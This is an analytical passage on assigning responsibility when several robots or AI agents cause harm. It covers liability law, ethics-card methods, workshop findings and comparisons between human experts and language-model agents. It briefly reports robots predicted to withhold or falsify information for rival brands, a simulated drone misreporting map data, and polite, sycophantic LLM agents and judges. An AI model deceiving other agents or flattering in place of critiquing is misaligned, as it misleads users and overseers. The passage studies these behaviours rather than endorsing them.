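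*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the analysis to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If they brake, car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop and car 2 has a 60% chance. The cars crash if neither stops. Neither brakes, so they crash.

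| Cars that choose not to brake | Chance of a crash if any other car brakes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.60 |
| Car 2 only | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Mu and Najib divide responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a standard game-theory method for sharing out a joint result. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. If car 1 comes first, its choice raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.60, an increase of 0.48. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 1, an increase of 0.80. The average is 0.64. The same calculation for car 2 gives increases of 0.08 and 0.40, which average 0.24.

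The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both cars had braked, and nobody is responsible for that. An insurer could use these figures more easily than Chockler and Halpern's because they divide exactly the risk that the cars could have avoided.

Car 1 has the larger share of responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. This is reasonable after the crash, but beforehand it gives owners a reason not to fit better brakes. If the owner of car 2 had fitted brakes as good as car 1's and the car still hadn't used them, its share would have doubled to 0.48. The solution is to count buying brakes as one of the owner's decisions, so that an owner who saves money on them also bears responsibility for that. All these calculations depend on which decisions the analyst includes, and rival companies would have good reason to argue over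 which ones to count.

### Whether swarms need a new idea of responsibility

The measures described so far start by identifying individual agents and then determine what each could have done. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2011 that the analysis of swarms should not start with individuals. Writing about military robots, he pointed out that no single robot in a swarm controls what the group does. The action belongs to the whole, which includes people as well as machines. Traditional theories of responsibility would fail if armies adopted such systems, because those theories require a responsible person to have full control of an action. A new theory would treat responsibility as distributed among the people and machines in the network, so nobody could simply assign it to one or a few of them.

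Coeckelbergh left this theory undeveloped. One difficulty is that a robot that bears part of the responsibility can't apologise, pay damages or go to prison. If machines bear a fifth of the responsibility for a death, either someone else must answer for that fifth or the victim's family gets no redress for it.

The argument also seems weaker for a swarm with one owner. An army that releases 500 drones can't predict where each will fly, but it could have kept them on the ground. Naumov and Tao's definition makes whoever had the power to prevent the launch responsible for what followed. Coeckelbergh's view fits better when nobody launched the whole group, such as when four companies' delivery robots crowd a hospital entrance. Perhaps no company could clear the entrance by withdrawing only its own robots.

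*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. It sets four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals fairly: responsibility requires a causal contribution, can't exceed what a person could have predicted, must be more than trivial for at least one participant, and must add up to the whole. The paper proves that, in its model, no assignment can meet all four conditions when people and agents influence each other in a loop and the agents are autonomous enough.

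As a loose example, if a doctor could have predicted 20% of a bad outcome and a developer 30%, they can bear at most 50% of the responsibility between them, and nobody bears the rest. In the model, an agent's relevant autonomy is the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for how far it acts outside human approval and one for how far it forms beliefs independently of its supervisor. The threshold depends on the size of the smallest loop. For a loop of one person and one agent, it is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so an agent that scores 0.8 on both measures would exceed it with a product of 0.64.

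Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no amount of oversight or auditing can fix this without reducing the agents' autonomy. Their simulations of 3,000 artificial groups agree with the theorem, but the simulations test only the mathematics, not whether real organisations fit the model. The result also depends on accepting all four conditions, and legal rules often don't meet all four. For example, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it took every care. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability, under which several defendants are held responsible together for a single harm, as a precedent for what should replace individual responsibility.

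Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap to fill. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several of them. Daniel Tigard thinks the supposed gap disappears once people clarify what they mean by responsibility. Christian List suggests that AI systems might be responsible in their own right, much as companies are. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, Peter Königs thinks such gaps are not a serious problem because existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces the gaps to how people structure delegation and maintains that responsibility stays with humans.

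The sceptics are probably right that some person or company could usually have acted differently. Somebody chose the voting rule for the loan panel, and somebody could have limited the number of robots at the hospital. But a patient whose stretcher was stuck outside needs to know which of four companies to sue, and "whoever designed the arrangement" doesn't identify one if nobody designed it. List's comparison with companies also overlooks the fact that an AI agent normally lacks the money and legal address that a company has. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold to account either the AI system itself or a party connected with it, for example a traceable owner.

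### What the law does when several companies' machines cause damage

The law can make companies pay without first settling these arguments. The EU's main instrument is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on liability for defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and, according to the European Parliament's summary, counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

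Suppose a vacuum cleaner sends a false map to another company's robot arm, the arm fails to check for obstacles, and a guest suffers an injury that causes €30,000 in damage. If both products are defective, the directive makes both companies *jointly and severally* liable, so the guest can claim the full €30,000 from either one without waiting for them to settle who was more to blame. The company that pays can then pursue the other for its share under national law. If one company is bankrupt, the other bears the loss.

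EUbusiness reports that the rules also ease the burden of proof for victims who face excessive difficulty proving their claim, for example because the case is technically complex. An accident involving two robots that had exchanged thousands of messages beforehand would be a good candidate.

The directive works less well when no single product is defective. The robots that crowd a hospital entrance, for example, may all work as their makers intended. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This plausibly covers a robot arm and a vacuum cleaner in the same home, but less clearly covers competitors' robots that happen to meet on a public pavement.

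It also leaves out purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. Someone wrongly denied a loan because of three agents' secret vote would have to rely on other laws, such as contract, discrimination or negligence law.

Negligence claims require proof of fault, which is especially hard to establish when many parties contributed to the harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along an AI system's supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports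 that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring such rules back.

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* argues that responsibility can come from any control or influence over the events that led to a harm, whereas traditional liability looks for one or a few parties closely connected to it. Several parties may therefore have overlapping duties. On this view, the hospital might share responsibility for the crowd at its entrance, because it was the only party that could count all the robots.

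Criminal law is harder to adapt because it usually requires a guilty mind. Krook describes agents that hire people through online platforms to run errands, each of which may look harmless. The people may not know that they are helping to commit a crime, the user may have asked for something legal, and the agent has no mind in the legal sense. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for harm to the public, but considers it impractical to punish the agents themselves. Strict liability would allow convictions without proof of a guilty mind, but some of the people convicted would have meant no harm. Convicting them is much easier to defend if the penalty is a fine than if it is a prison sentence.

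Whatever the rule, a court has to know what happened. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what each agent did and was supposed to do, so that investigators can work out which conduct caused the harm. Such records could help the two robot companies divide the €30,000. But they would have to come from both companies' machines, and a company that expects to lose the dispute has little reason to keep good records unless the law requires it.

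## Finding ethical concerns in expert workshops

Records and liability rules mostly help after an accident. To prevent one, designers have to think of the danger before they sell the robots, but people often overlook moral issues even in an ordinary news story. Researchers based mainly in Finland have tried to improve designers' *moral awareness*, their ability to notice moral issues in a situation. They began with a deck of question cards and later held workshops on robots from rival brands.

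### ECCOLA's 21 cards

ECCOLA is a deck of 21 cards that prompts software developers to think about AI ethics while they work. A group at the University of Jyväskylä based it mainly on guidelines from the European Union and the engineering association IEEE. As Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021) explain in *ECCOLA*, the cards give developers questions to answer themselves, because ethical questions rarely have clearly correct answers.

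The cards cover eight themes. One card is for analysis, such as working out who the system affects, and six are about transparency. The rest cover safety and security, fairness, data, human agency and oversight, wellbeing, and accountability. Each card explains why its topic matters, lists questions or actions, gives a practical example and leaves half its space blank for notes.

Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020), in an earlier paper also called *ECCOLA*, print the card on communication. The card's questions for developers cover what the system is for, what they tell users about it, whether users know they are dealing with an AI, how the company uses feedback, and whether the general public needs information. The example on the card contrasts a company that explains what data it collects and why with a phone app whose only explanation is that it needs the camera and storage.

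If the makers of a household robot arm used this card, they would probably write a clearer manual and add a way to send complaints. But the card's questions are about the system's purpose, what the company tells people and how it uses their feedback. None would lead the developers to consider what information the arm shares with a competitor's vacuum cleaner.

A team uses the cards alongside its usual way of working, typically in *sprints*, short periods of development with their own goals. Before each sprint, the team chooses the relevant cards and writes down why it chose them and left out the others. During the sprint, the developers keep the cards at hand and note on them what they discussed and did. At the end, they check that they did what they planned and revise the selection.

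Suppose the arm's developers spend a sprint adding a camera. They choose the card on privacy and data, decide that the arm should blur faces before storing an image, and write this on the card. At the end of the sprint, they find that the blurring fails in poor light, so they keep the card for the next sprint. Anyone who later investigates a complaint about the camera can read what the team knew and when.

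Vakkuri and colleagues also recommend sorting the deck into three piles before work begins, one for planning, one for development, and one for the end of the project. The last pile is for when the team needs to review a decision or something unexpected has happened. The team can leave out cards that don't apply, as long as it records the reason.

New users practise by designing a fictional product in groups of about five. They work in three sprints of 15 to 25 minutes, with new requirements each time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, they designed an app to track the disease and limit its spread.

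### What the trials of ECCOLA found

Before they created ECCOLA, the researchers had five student teams use RESOLVEDD, a decision method from business ethics. The method led the students to discuss ethics, but their commitment quickly disappeared once they no longer had to use it.

In early 2019, 27 student teams tried three successive versions of ECCOLA while developing ideas for autonomous ships. Their notes showed that they had analysed ethical problems and changed their ideas as a result. However, the teams found the method cumbersome, and they used whichever cards seemed useful instead of following the fixed process in the instructions. Vakkuri and colleagues therefore made the cards easier to use separately.

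Two developers on a blockchain project then used an adapted deck, averaging six cards per round of work. That seems realistic for busy people, but a team that uses six of 21 cards relies heavily on noticing which ones it needs, and the cards are supposed to help it do that.

These trials had no comparison group, but a later classroom experiment did. Fifteen student teams wrote 298 *user stories*, which are short statements of what someone needs from a program, such as "As a parent, I can switch off the camera, so that my children have some privacy." Nine teams had four ECCOLA cards. The other six had cards that covered writing user stories but not ethics.

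The researchers classed 61% of the ECCOLA teams' stories as more about people than about technology, compared with 31% of the other teams' stories. The ECCOLA teams also scored 61% on a standard checklist for well-written user stories, while the other teams scored 53%.

Oddly, the ECCOLA teams paid no more attention than the others to the topics on their cards. Three of the four cards were about security, privacy and reliability, yet security came up in 15% of the stories in both groups. The content differed most clearly in usability, which came up in 29% of the ECCOLA teams' stories and 9% of the others'. A usability request, such as one for bigger buttons, is about people but does little to protect them from harm. The ECCOLA teams also had more experience with development based on user stories, which may explain part of their advantage.

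*Making ethics practical* developed ethical user stories further, using 689 stories from students and industry over three rounds. Vakkuri and colleagues accept that there is no benchmark for whether a system is ethical enough. Trials like these can therefore show that developers discuss ethics more or write about people more, but not that their products do less harm.

The deck also has gaps that matter when machines share data. *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (Agbese, Alanen and colleagues, 2021) compared the cards with good governance practice and found that ECCOLA fully supports corporate governance but only partly supports the governance of data and information.

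Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* that the cards don't provide an overall assessment of a product. They propose giving each person with a stake in the product 21 tokens to distribute among the cards, so that the cards with the most tokens get priority. They had not tested this. It would bring more people into the decision, but a lawyer or customer worried about rival robots would have no card to put tokens on.

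### 149 concerns about robots that cooperate

In *Beyond 100 Ethical Concerns in the Development of Robot-to-Robot Cooperation*, Rousi, Vakkuri and colleagues (2022) examined whether ECCOLA would suit robots that work together. Ten researchers at a workshop listed 149 ethical concerns. An external researcher analysed the list for common themes, which the team then compared with ECCOLA.

Based on the comparison, Rousi and colleagues called for expanding ECCOLA and for urgent attention to cooperation and confrontation between robots. Three of them had helped develop ECCOLA, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults, although a gap in it would also give them a good reason to start a new project.

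The 149 concerns may include duplicates, because ten people who think about the same robots will often have the same ideas. If each problem appeared three times on average, there would be only about 50 different problems. The total also depends on how finely people divide their ideas. For example, "robots might lie" could be one concern or several about maps, batteries and unfinished jobs. The call to expand the deck doesn't depend on the total, however, because one serious problem that the deck misses would justify a new card.

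Such a card could follow the usual format. It might first explain that robots from competing companies can have reasons to mislead or obstruct each other. It could then ask what information the arm shares with robots of other brands, whether it shares more with its own brand, how it checks the information it receives, and who would notice if another robot blocked it. The practical example could be the family whose lamp broke because a vacuum cleaner withheld its map.

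A company that profits from withholding maps might leave this card out of every sprint. But under ECCOLA's rules it would have to write down why, and "not relevant" would be an unconvincing reason for a product designed to share a living room with other robots.

### The two household workshops

In 2023, Rousi and colleagues held two workshops about the home with two vacuum cleaners and a robot arm from a different company. Eleven people took part, with eight in each workshop and five attending both. The nine men and two women were all researchers at doctoral level or above, in fields ranging from robotics and software engineering to cognitive science, communication and social ethics.

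The February workshop ran for two days in a laboratory equipped with flipcharts and sticky notes, and one person joined by video. The group first reviewed the scenario so that everyone had the same home in mind. Each participant then spent 30 minutes alone drawing a mind map of ethical concerns. This was a good idea because the first person to speak in a group can easily set the agenda.

Next, the participants compared their maps and added concerns that came up in the discussion. They identified the technical layers of the robots where the concerns arose, such as the sensors or the messages between machines. Finally, they began to build a framework for developers.

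The June workshop took place by video call with a shared online whiteboard. The participants again heard the scenario and spent 30 minutes making mind maps alone. This time, the researchers had prepared a draft grid of technical layers from the February results, and the participants went through it together. They then revised the layers and the framework.

After each workshop, the researchers copied the notes into a spreadsheet, grouped them into themes and counted how often each theme came up. They found 21 themes across the two workshops. The table shows the six themes for which Rousi and colleagues discuss figures from both workshops, with each theme's share of all mentions in brackets.

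| Theme | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 17 (27.9%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| Trustworthiness and virtue | 5 (8.2%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Human oversight | 5 (8.2%) | 4 (5%) |
| Maleficence (intent to harm) | 3 (4.9%) | 4 (5%) |
| Logic and standards | 2 (3.3%) | 4 (5%) |
| Executive function (how a robot sets and ranks its goals) | 2 (3.3%) | 2 (2.5%) |

In February, the most common themes were communication, with 17 of 61 mentions, cooperation, with 10, and user experience, with 6. In June, the participants spread their concerns over more themes. Diversity was the most common, with 8 mentions, or 10%, which implies a total of about 80. These mentions were mostly about whether different people could use the robots and instruct them in the way that suited them.

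By the one-machine test, diversity is mostly not an interaction concern. Communication and cooperation, which made up 44% of the February mentions, are more likely to be specific to groups of machines, although communication also included how people talk to robots. The June workshop produced a broader list, but its leading theme had less to do with robots working together.

### What the experts expected from rival brands

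The most distinctive predictions concerned competition. Rousi and colleagues report that the experts expected robots to withhold information from robots of other brands, give them false information and put obstacles in their way. They also expected robots to refuse to share tasks. Rousi and colleagues admit that these tactics may seem childish, but argue that people and companies will do anything to gain an advantage.

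Participants also worried that a company's objectives could determine which goals its robots put first. They often brought up Amazon's interest in Roomba vacuum cleaners, which raised questions about who would receive data from people's homes. Another worry was lock-in, where customers have to stay logged in to one company's system to use what they have bought.

Withholding information is probably the most likely of these tactics. A company can do it by not releasing a map, and can easily find an excuse if anyone complains. Sending a false map is riskier, because an engineer could compare it with the room and show that it was wrong. Blocking is the riskiest, since the family would see the vacuum cleaner park in front of the arm every morning and soon get annoyed.

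The experts did not test any of these predictions. The prediction about false information now has some support, at least in simulation, where the drone misreported the value of map cells to another drone. The prediction that household robots would deliberately block other brands still rests on the experts' judgement.

### The MORUL grid

The workshops produced a framework called MORUL. Its first version is a grid with six technical layers and three columns, for safety, security and society. Safety can be taken to mean protection from accidents, and security to mean protection from attacks and misuse of data. Society covers wider effects, such as unfairness or dependence on one company.

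The table fills in the grid with invented examples for an arm that joins two vacuum cleaners from another company.

| Layer | Safety | Security | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction: how people and robots communicate | A resident shouts "stop" and only the arm obeys | A visitor gives the arm an order, and it passes the order on to the cleaners | The cleaners take orders through the arm, which can't understand one resident's accent |
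| Sensing: cameras and other sensors | A cleaner mistakes the arm's base for furniture, and then the arm moves | A hacker reaches the arm's camera through a cleaner | The robots' combined records show who visits and when |
| Deliberation: how a robot chooses goals and actions | The arm and a cleaner each expect the other to give way | A message from a hacked cleaner changes the arm's goals | The arm puts its manufacturer's sales ahead of the family's needs |
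| Behaviour: movements and physical actions | The arm puts a toy in a cleaner's path, and the cleaner pushes it onto the stairs | A hacked cleaner asks the arm to open the front door | A cleaner obstructs the arm until the family replaces it |
| Communication: messages between robots | A cleaner withholds its map, and the arm breaks a lamp | The arm forwards a cleaner's map to a company the family has never dealt with | The robots exchange data in messages that residents can't follow |
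| System of systems: company servers and other connected devices | A server fails, and the robots lose track of each other | A leak from one company exposes data from all three robots | Only robots of the same brand work well together, so the family can't easily switch |

A reader can repeat the exercise by choosing a real room and listing the machines in it, who made them and who uses the room. For each cell, it helps to write a full sentence that names the machine, what it does and who suffers. A designer can look for the problem in "The arm forwards the cleaner's map to its manufacturer", but "privacy" is too vague to act on.

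The toy on the stairs shows how to check an entry by considering each robot alone. The arm leaves a toy on the landing, a cleaner pushes it onto the top step, and a resident trips. Without the cleaner, the toy would have stayed on the landing, and without the arm, it would not have been in the cleaner's way. This is an interaction concern because the danger comes from both robots together. The designers could have the arm put toys only in a box, or have it send the cleaners the toys' locations. The box is better because it works even if the cleaners fail to act on the message.

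Some entries will fail this check, such as a camera that records a resident in the bath. The designers should still address these concerns, but they don't need MORUL to find them.

MORUL is also meant to show when to look for each concern, because Rousi and colleagues think designers can't foresee everything before development starts. The company could test for the toy problem with other brands' vacuum cleaners before selling the arm. It could check for lost server connections at every software update. Some effects on society, such as families being unable to switch brands, may become visible only after thousands of people have bought the robots, when a change could be very expensive.

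The same concern can fit several cells. The broken lamp is a safety problem in the communication layer, but if the manufacturer withheld the map to sell its own arm, the cause lies in the robot's goals or in the company's strategy. Rousi and colleagues place business above the whole grid because it influences every layer. That is reasonable, but it leaves rivalry, the workshops' most distinctive finding, without its own row or column, so a team could fill in all 18 cells and still overlook it. To help catch it, the team could simply ask, for each cell, which company would gain if the problem were never fixed.

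### How far to trust the results

The researchers acted as their own subjects, choosing the scenario, listing the concerns, sorting them into themes and counting them. They chose this approach deliberately as a safe way to explore a new subject, and they checked the themes with each other. But the scenario included an arm from a different company, so conflict between brands was likely to come up. A group that heard about three robots from one manufacturer might have worried more about that manufacturer's power over the home. The 2022 study was better in one respect, because someone from outside the workshop analysed the list.

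The experts may well have owned vacuum cleaners, but none took part as an ordinary user. A parent with a toddler, a professional cleaner or somebody who uses a walking frame would probably have noticed other concerns. Rousi and colleagues regret the small number of participants and would have liked more people from law, software engineering, robotics and psychology. Adding them would be useful, but it would still leave out people taking part as ordinary users.

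The counts are a poor measure of importance. Reliability and recovery came up only once in February, yet an arm that fails while holding a pan of boiling water could do more harm than a dozen misunderstandings about who cleans the hall. The counts also depend on how the researchers label each note. A note about a false map could go under communication, maleficence or trustworthiness. If they had moved five of the 17 communication notes to maleficence, communication would have had 12 mentions, only two more than cooperation. A single participant who liked a topic could also have written several of the notes about it.

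The grid may have influenced the June results. Its top layer was human interaction, and most of the concerns about diversity, the leading theme, came from that layer. The wider spread of themes could mean that the grid worked, since a good checklist should make people consider areas they would otherwise ignore. It could also mean that people wrote something in each cell just to fill it. Rousi and colleagues give the workshop's length as one hour in one part of the paper and two hours in another. Even if it lasted two hours, the 30 minutes of mind-mapping would have left at most five minutes for each of the 18 cells.

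The June workshop also differed in other ways, including that it was held by video and that three of its eight participants were new. The other five had attended in February, so it was not independent confirmation either. A fairer test would give the grid to one new group and blank paper to another, with the same scenario and the same amount of time.

Rousi and colleagues describe their method as exploratory and its purpose as identifying potential ethical problems. This is a good answer to the complaints about counting, because one convincing example is enough to show that designers should consider a possibility, however many people thought of it. It is a less convincing answer to the complaint about missing users, because the workshops were supposed to help people notice concerns, and what a group notices depends on who is in it.

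Rousi and colleagues planned to apply MORUL to working demonstrations and prototypes, but no one appears to have tested it on real robots by late 2026.

In a simple first test, one team of designers could fill in the grid for a robot arm and two vacuum cleaners while another used ECCOLA's cards. Researchers could then run the real machines together in a furnished flat for a month and count how many of the problems each team had predicted. They should also count the predicted problems that never happened, since a team could otherwise score well by listing everything it could think of. A month would be long enough to reveal problems such as toys on the stairs, but too short to show whether a manufacturer would start withholding maps once it had its own arm to sell.

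## Comparing human experts with language models at finding concerns

Experts are expensive and hard to bring together, so it would help if language models could find some of the same concerns. Rousi and colleagues tried this in an early experiment. After their two household workshops with people, they held a third whose participants were all GPT-3.5 agents.

Two teams of three agents discussed the ethics of multi-robot systems that use language models. In turn, each agent summarised the topic, reflected on what the others had written, listed new ideas and ended with a critique for the next agent to build on. A seventh agent, the judge, played a recruiter and decided which team deserved an imaginary job as an AI ethics analyst.

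The paper describes this set-up inconsistently. The abstract gives a total of seven agents but six per team, the introduction mentions only three agents, and the method section gives three per team, the only team size that fits a total of seven. The method section also gives 5 rounds of discussion for one team and 15 for the other, while the results section gives 15 for both.

How to interpret the results depends on how many rounds each team had. The teams produced 103 ideas, which the researchers sorted into problem themes and solution themes. The teams shared five problem themes, while 6 others came only from Team 1 and 19 only from Team 2. If Team 2 had three times as many rounds, it would be expected to have about three times as many themes of its own. If both had 15 rounds, then two teams with the same model and similar instructions performed very differently, and a single run of each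 is a poor guide to what the model can do.

Team 2's list also has fewer distinct concerns than entries. It lists environmental impact and ecological impact separately, and four other entries, such as privacy and data security, largely repeat themes that both teams shared. One of those shared themes, "ethical considerations", only restates the task.

### What people and agents noticed

The agents mostly raised concerns that already appear in AI guidelines, such as privacy, bias, transparency and job losses. They also kept proposing solutions, such as audits and public education, although the task was to find problems. The human experts paid more attention to deceit, corporate conduct and rivalry. None of the agents' 30 problem themes is clearly about how one robot treats another.

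Rousi and colleagues suggest that the agents' output included less about companies because commercial models may have a corporate bias built in. A simpler explanation is that the human experts considered a home with robots from two manufacturers, while the agents' project description, "build a team of large language model agents cooperating", contained nothing to suggest that anyone was competing.

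The agents did raise one concern that the human experts missed, that people might depend too much on the technology. A family can depend too much on a single robot, but having several can make this worse. If a robot arm always clears the floor for the vacuum cleaners, the floors also stay dirty when the arm breaks. The researchers propose keeping people involved even where a system could run without them, so that they understand what it does and can make other plans when it fails.

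Two lists of concerns can mostly agree and still share a serious omission. Neither the people nor the agents mentioned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices, and the researchers noticed this gap afterwards. A robot that spoke in a relative's voice, for example, could persuade someone to open the front door.

### Polite agents

The agents responded to each other formulaically, thanking the previous agent and praising its ideas before suggesting improvements. The judge also began by complimenting both teams. One critique printed in the paper describes the earlier ideas as effective and recommends including specific examples or case studies. That advice would suit almost any text, and it doesn't identify any weak ideas.

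This behaviour led Rousi and colleagues to warn that kind words could hide harmful aims. They cite linguistics research on how politeness can be used to manipulate people, and want people to be able to find out why robots communicate as they do.

The workshop showed no sign of deceit, and the model's polite wording probably comes from its training. Still, a program that summarised robots' messages for people could leave out the polite phrases, which would make it easier to see what one robot is requesting from another.

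Politeness can also make agents less effective at finding concerns. Agents already tend to agree with one another after discussion, and an agent that starts by praising an idea is unlikely to reject it. Some developers of agent teams give one agent the sole job of criticising, which may help.

### Why the contest was uneven

The human experts had a specific household to consider and, in their second workshop, a grid of technical layers to work through. The language-model agents had neither. They began discussing facial recognition early, which the researchers think is why privacy became a main concern. If they had started with a different example, such as a robot arm knocking things over, they might have raised different concerns.

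The judge can't settle the matter because it compared the two teams of agents only with each other. It also seems to have favoured whichever team wrote more. In trials where one team had a narrower project description, the judge always chose the other team, so the researchers gave both teams a general description. In the final run, it chose Team 2 for its more specific details and suggestions. A discussion with three times as many rounds has more room for breadth and detail, whether or not its ideas are better.

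Language models can be lenient judges in other fields too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal examination. It gave higher scores than the human examiners and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they had found.

The researchers who compared the human and agent lists were also the human participants. They knew which ideas were their own and may have found those more original than an outsider would. The experiment therefore can't show whether people or models are better at finding concerns. It does suggest that a model given a vague task will produce a list of familiar concerns.

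### Models as assistants

Later studies have mostly tested whether a model can help people anticipate harm, which is how a robot company would probably use one.

People and models can complement each other. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) asked 98 online workers and GPT-3 to complete the same short scenarios. Respondents took the role of someone affected by an AI system's mistake, such as a qualified applicant rejected by a hiring program, and explained how the mistake could cause harm. The researchers judged only 7% of the 4,113 answers to be nonsense or not harms.

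In the hiring scenarios, the workers' answers covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm for each affected party, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the two sets together covered 13.6. Part of this gain probably came from having twice as many answers, so a second group of workers might also have added new harms. Across all the scenarios, though, the workers wrote more about reputations and stereotypes, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities.

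These scenarios concerned mistakes by a single system. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) later used scenarios of the same kind to link harms to five types of bias. A designer could adapt the method to robots by changing the mistake. For example, a scenario might begin, "You are a guest, and a vacuum cleaner has sent the robot arm a false map." Both people and models would then have to consider a concern that arises from the robots' interaction.

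Practising with a model can also help people find more harms later without it. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows developers related news stories and possible harms while they write instructions for a model. Forty-two Google employees listed harms unaided for an email summariser, practised on another product with one of two versions of the tool or a written guide, and then listed harms unaided for an article summariser. On average, the groups that had used the two versions of Farsight found 2.4 and 3.0 more harms than before, while the group that had used the written guide found slightly fewer. Raters who didn't know which tool each person had used judged the extra harms to be about as likely and as severe as the earlier ones.

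*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) studied teams, so it is more comparable to the household workshops. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a chatbot companion or a system that helps allocate donated kidneys. Half the teams could use an assistant running GPT-4.1. The table shows how many ideas the teams produced.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
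|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

For the chatbot, teams with the assistant had 48% more ideas, but about half of the extra ideas were benefits, and they found only 20% more risks. For the kidney system, the paper reports a total increase of 22%, although the counts in the table give 41%. Most of the extra ideas were ways to reduce risks, and the number of risks rose by only four. With five teams in each condition, one talkative team could account for much of the difference.

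Raters considered the chatbot risks somewhat more plausible and severe when teams had the assistant, but no more original. For the kidney system, the assistant made no clear difference to plausibility or severity, perhaps because the subject requires more expertise. Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people identified themselves were more about whole systems and long-term effects, while the model's were mostly about its technical abilities. This resembles the difference between the concerns the experts raised about rival companies and those the agents raised about bias.

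The timing of the help also matters. Participants found it intrusive when an early version of the assistant offered ideas unasked, and most preferred to think of their own first. One participant noted that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions when time was short. A robot company could therefore let its designers finish their own list of concerns before they open the model's.

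A model can also help people choose more important risks. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts 25 minutes to identify three privacy risks in a product. Half had suggestions from GPT-4.1, and the others followed the same steps in a document. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing who had used the model. On a scale from 1 to 6, risks found with the model scored 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 for those found without it. Since each person submitted only three risks, the study can't show how many they overlooked.

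### Designing a fairer comparison

A better test would have everyone look for concerns in the same household, with robots from rival companies. One group of experts would work unaided, a second would use a language model, and the model would also work by itself. A third group, given a printed checklist, would show whether any improvement came from the model or just from having a structure to follow. The model should be recent, because even GPT-4.1 is far behind those available in late 2026.

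All the groups would have the same time limit, such as two hours. A model can write hundreds of concerns in a few minutes, so the limit should include the time people spend instructing it and reviewing its answers. Some of the professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed warned that a long list shifts the difficulty from thinking of harms to reading them all.

An editor would then merge duplicates and rewrite every concern in the same plain style, so that raters couldn't recognise a model by its wording. Each concern should be rated by several people who took no part in the workshops. In the *Farsight* study, agreement between raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), annotators accepted 93% of the model-generated risks, but agreement between them was also low.

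Models wouldn't be a reliable replacement for these raters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that a model's probability estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average. But in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), models generally rated cybersecurity risks lower than experts did, so a model could find a real danger and still rank it near the bottom.

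Finally, the researchers would check the predictions against real robots, as they would in a test of MORUL. They would have to leave the predicted problems unfixed to see whether those problems occur. The test home would therefore need cheap lamps, since the robots might break them, and an engineer with a stop button.

Suppose experts predict 40 problems and a language model predicts 200. Of the 20 problems that later occur, the experts predicted 12 and the model predicted 15. The model therefore found 75% of the real problems and the experts found 60%, but only 7.5% of the model's predictions came true, compared with 30% of the experts'. At five minutes per prediction, checking the experts' list takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and checking the model's takes almost 17 hours. If 9 of the correct predictions appear on both lists, the two lists together cover 18 of the 20 problems. Checking both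 may be worth the extra time when a mistake could injure someone.

Records of real incidents could extend the test beyond one home. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that matches new AI products with relevant cases from a collection of 2,034 incidents. Its recommendations beat a generic method's in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products from the following 20 months. A language model judged these comparisons, and people checked a sample. It judged whether past incidents seemed relevant to a product, not whether the product later caused a similar incident.

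People still contributed criteria for comparing cases, which the system had lacked. After 21 participants had tried it, Tang and colleagues added 13 criteria, including which vulnerable groups a product affects and what safeguards it already has.

To test predictions against such records, researchers would have to write the predictions down first and count only later incidents, because earlier ones may be in a model's training data. The records would also miss many incidents, since news outlets rarely report damage as minor as a broken lamp, and a family may never find out that a vacuum cleaner withheld its map.

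*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who volunteer to test tools for responsible AI are more likely to already care about the subject. A robot company should also include in its tests engineers who would not have volunteered, since they may be designing the robot arm.

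## Assessing ethical risk for single robots and whole swarms

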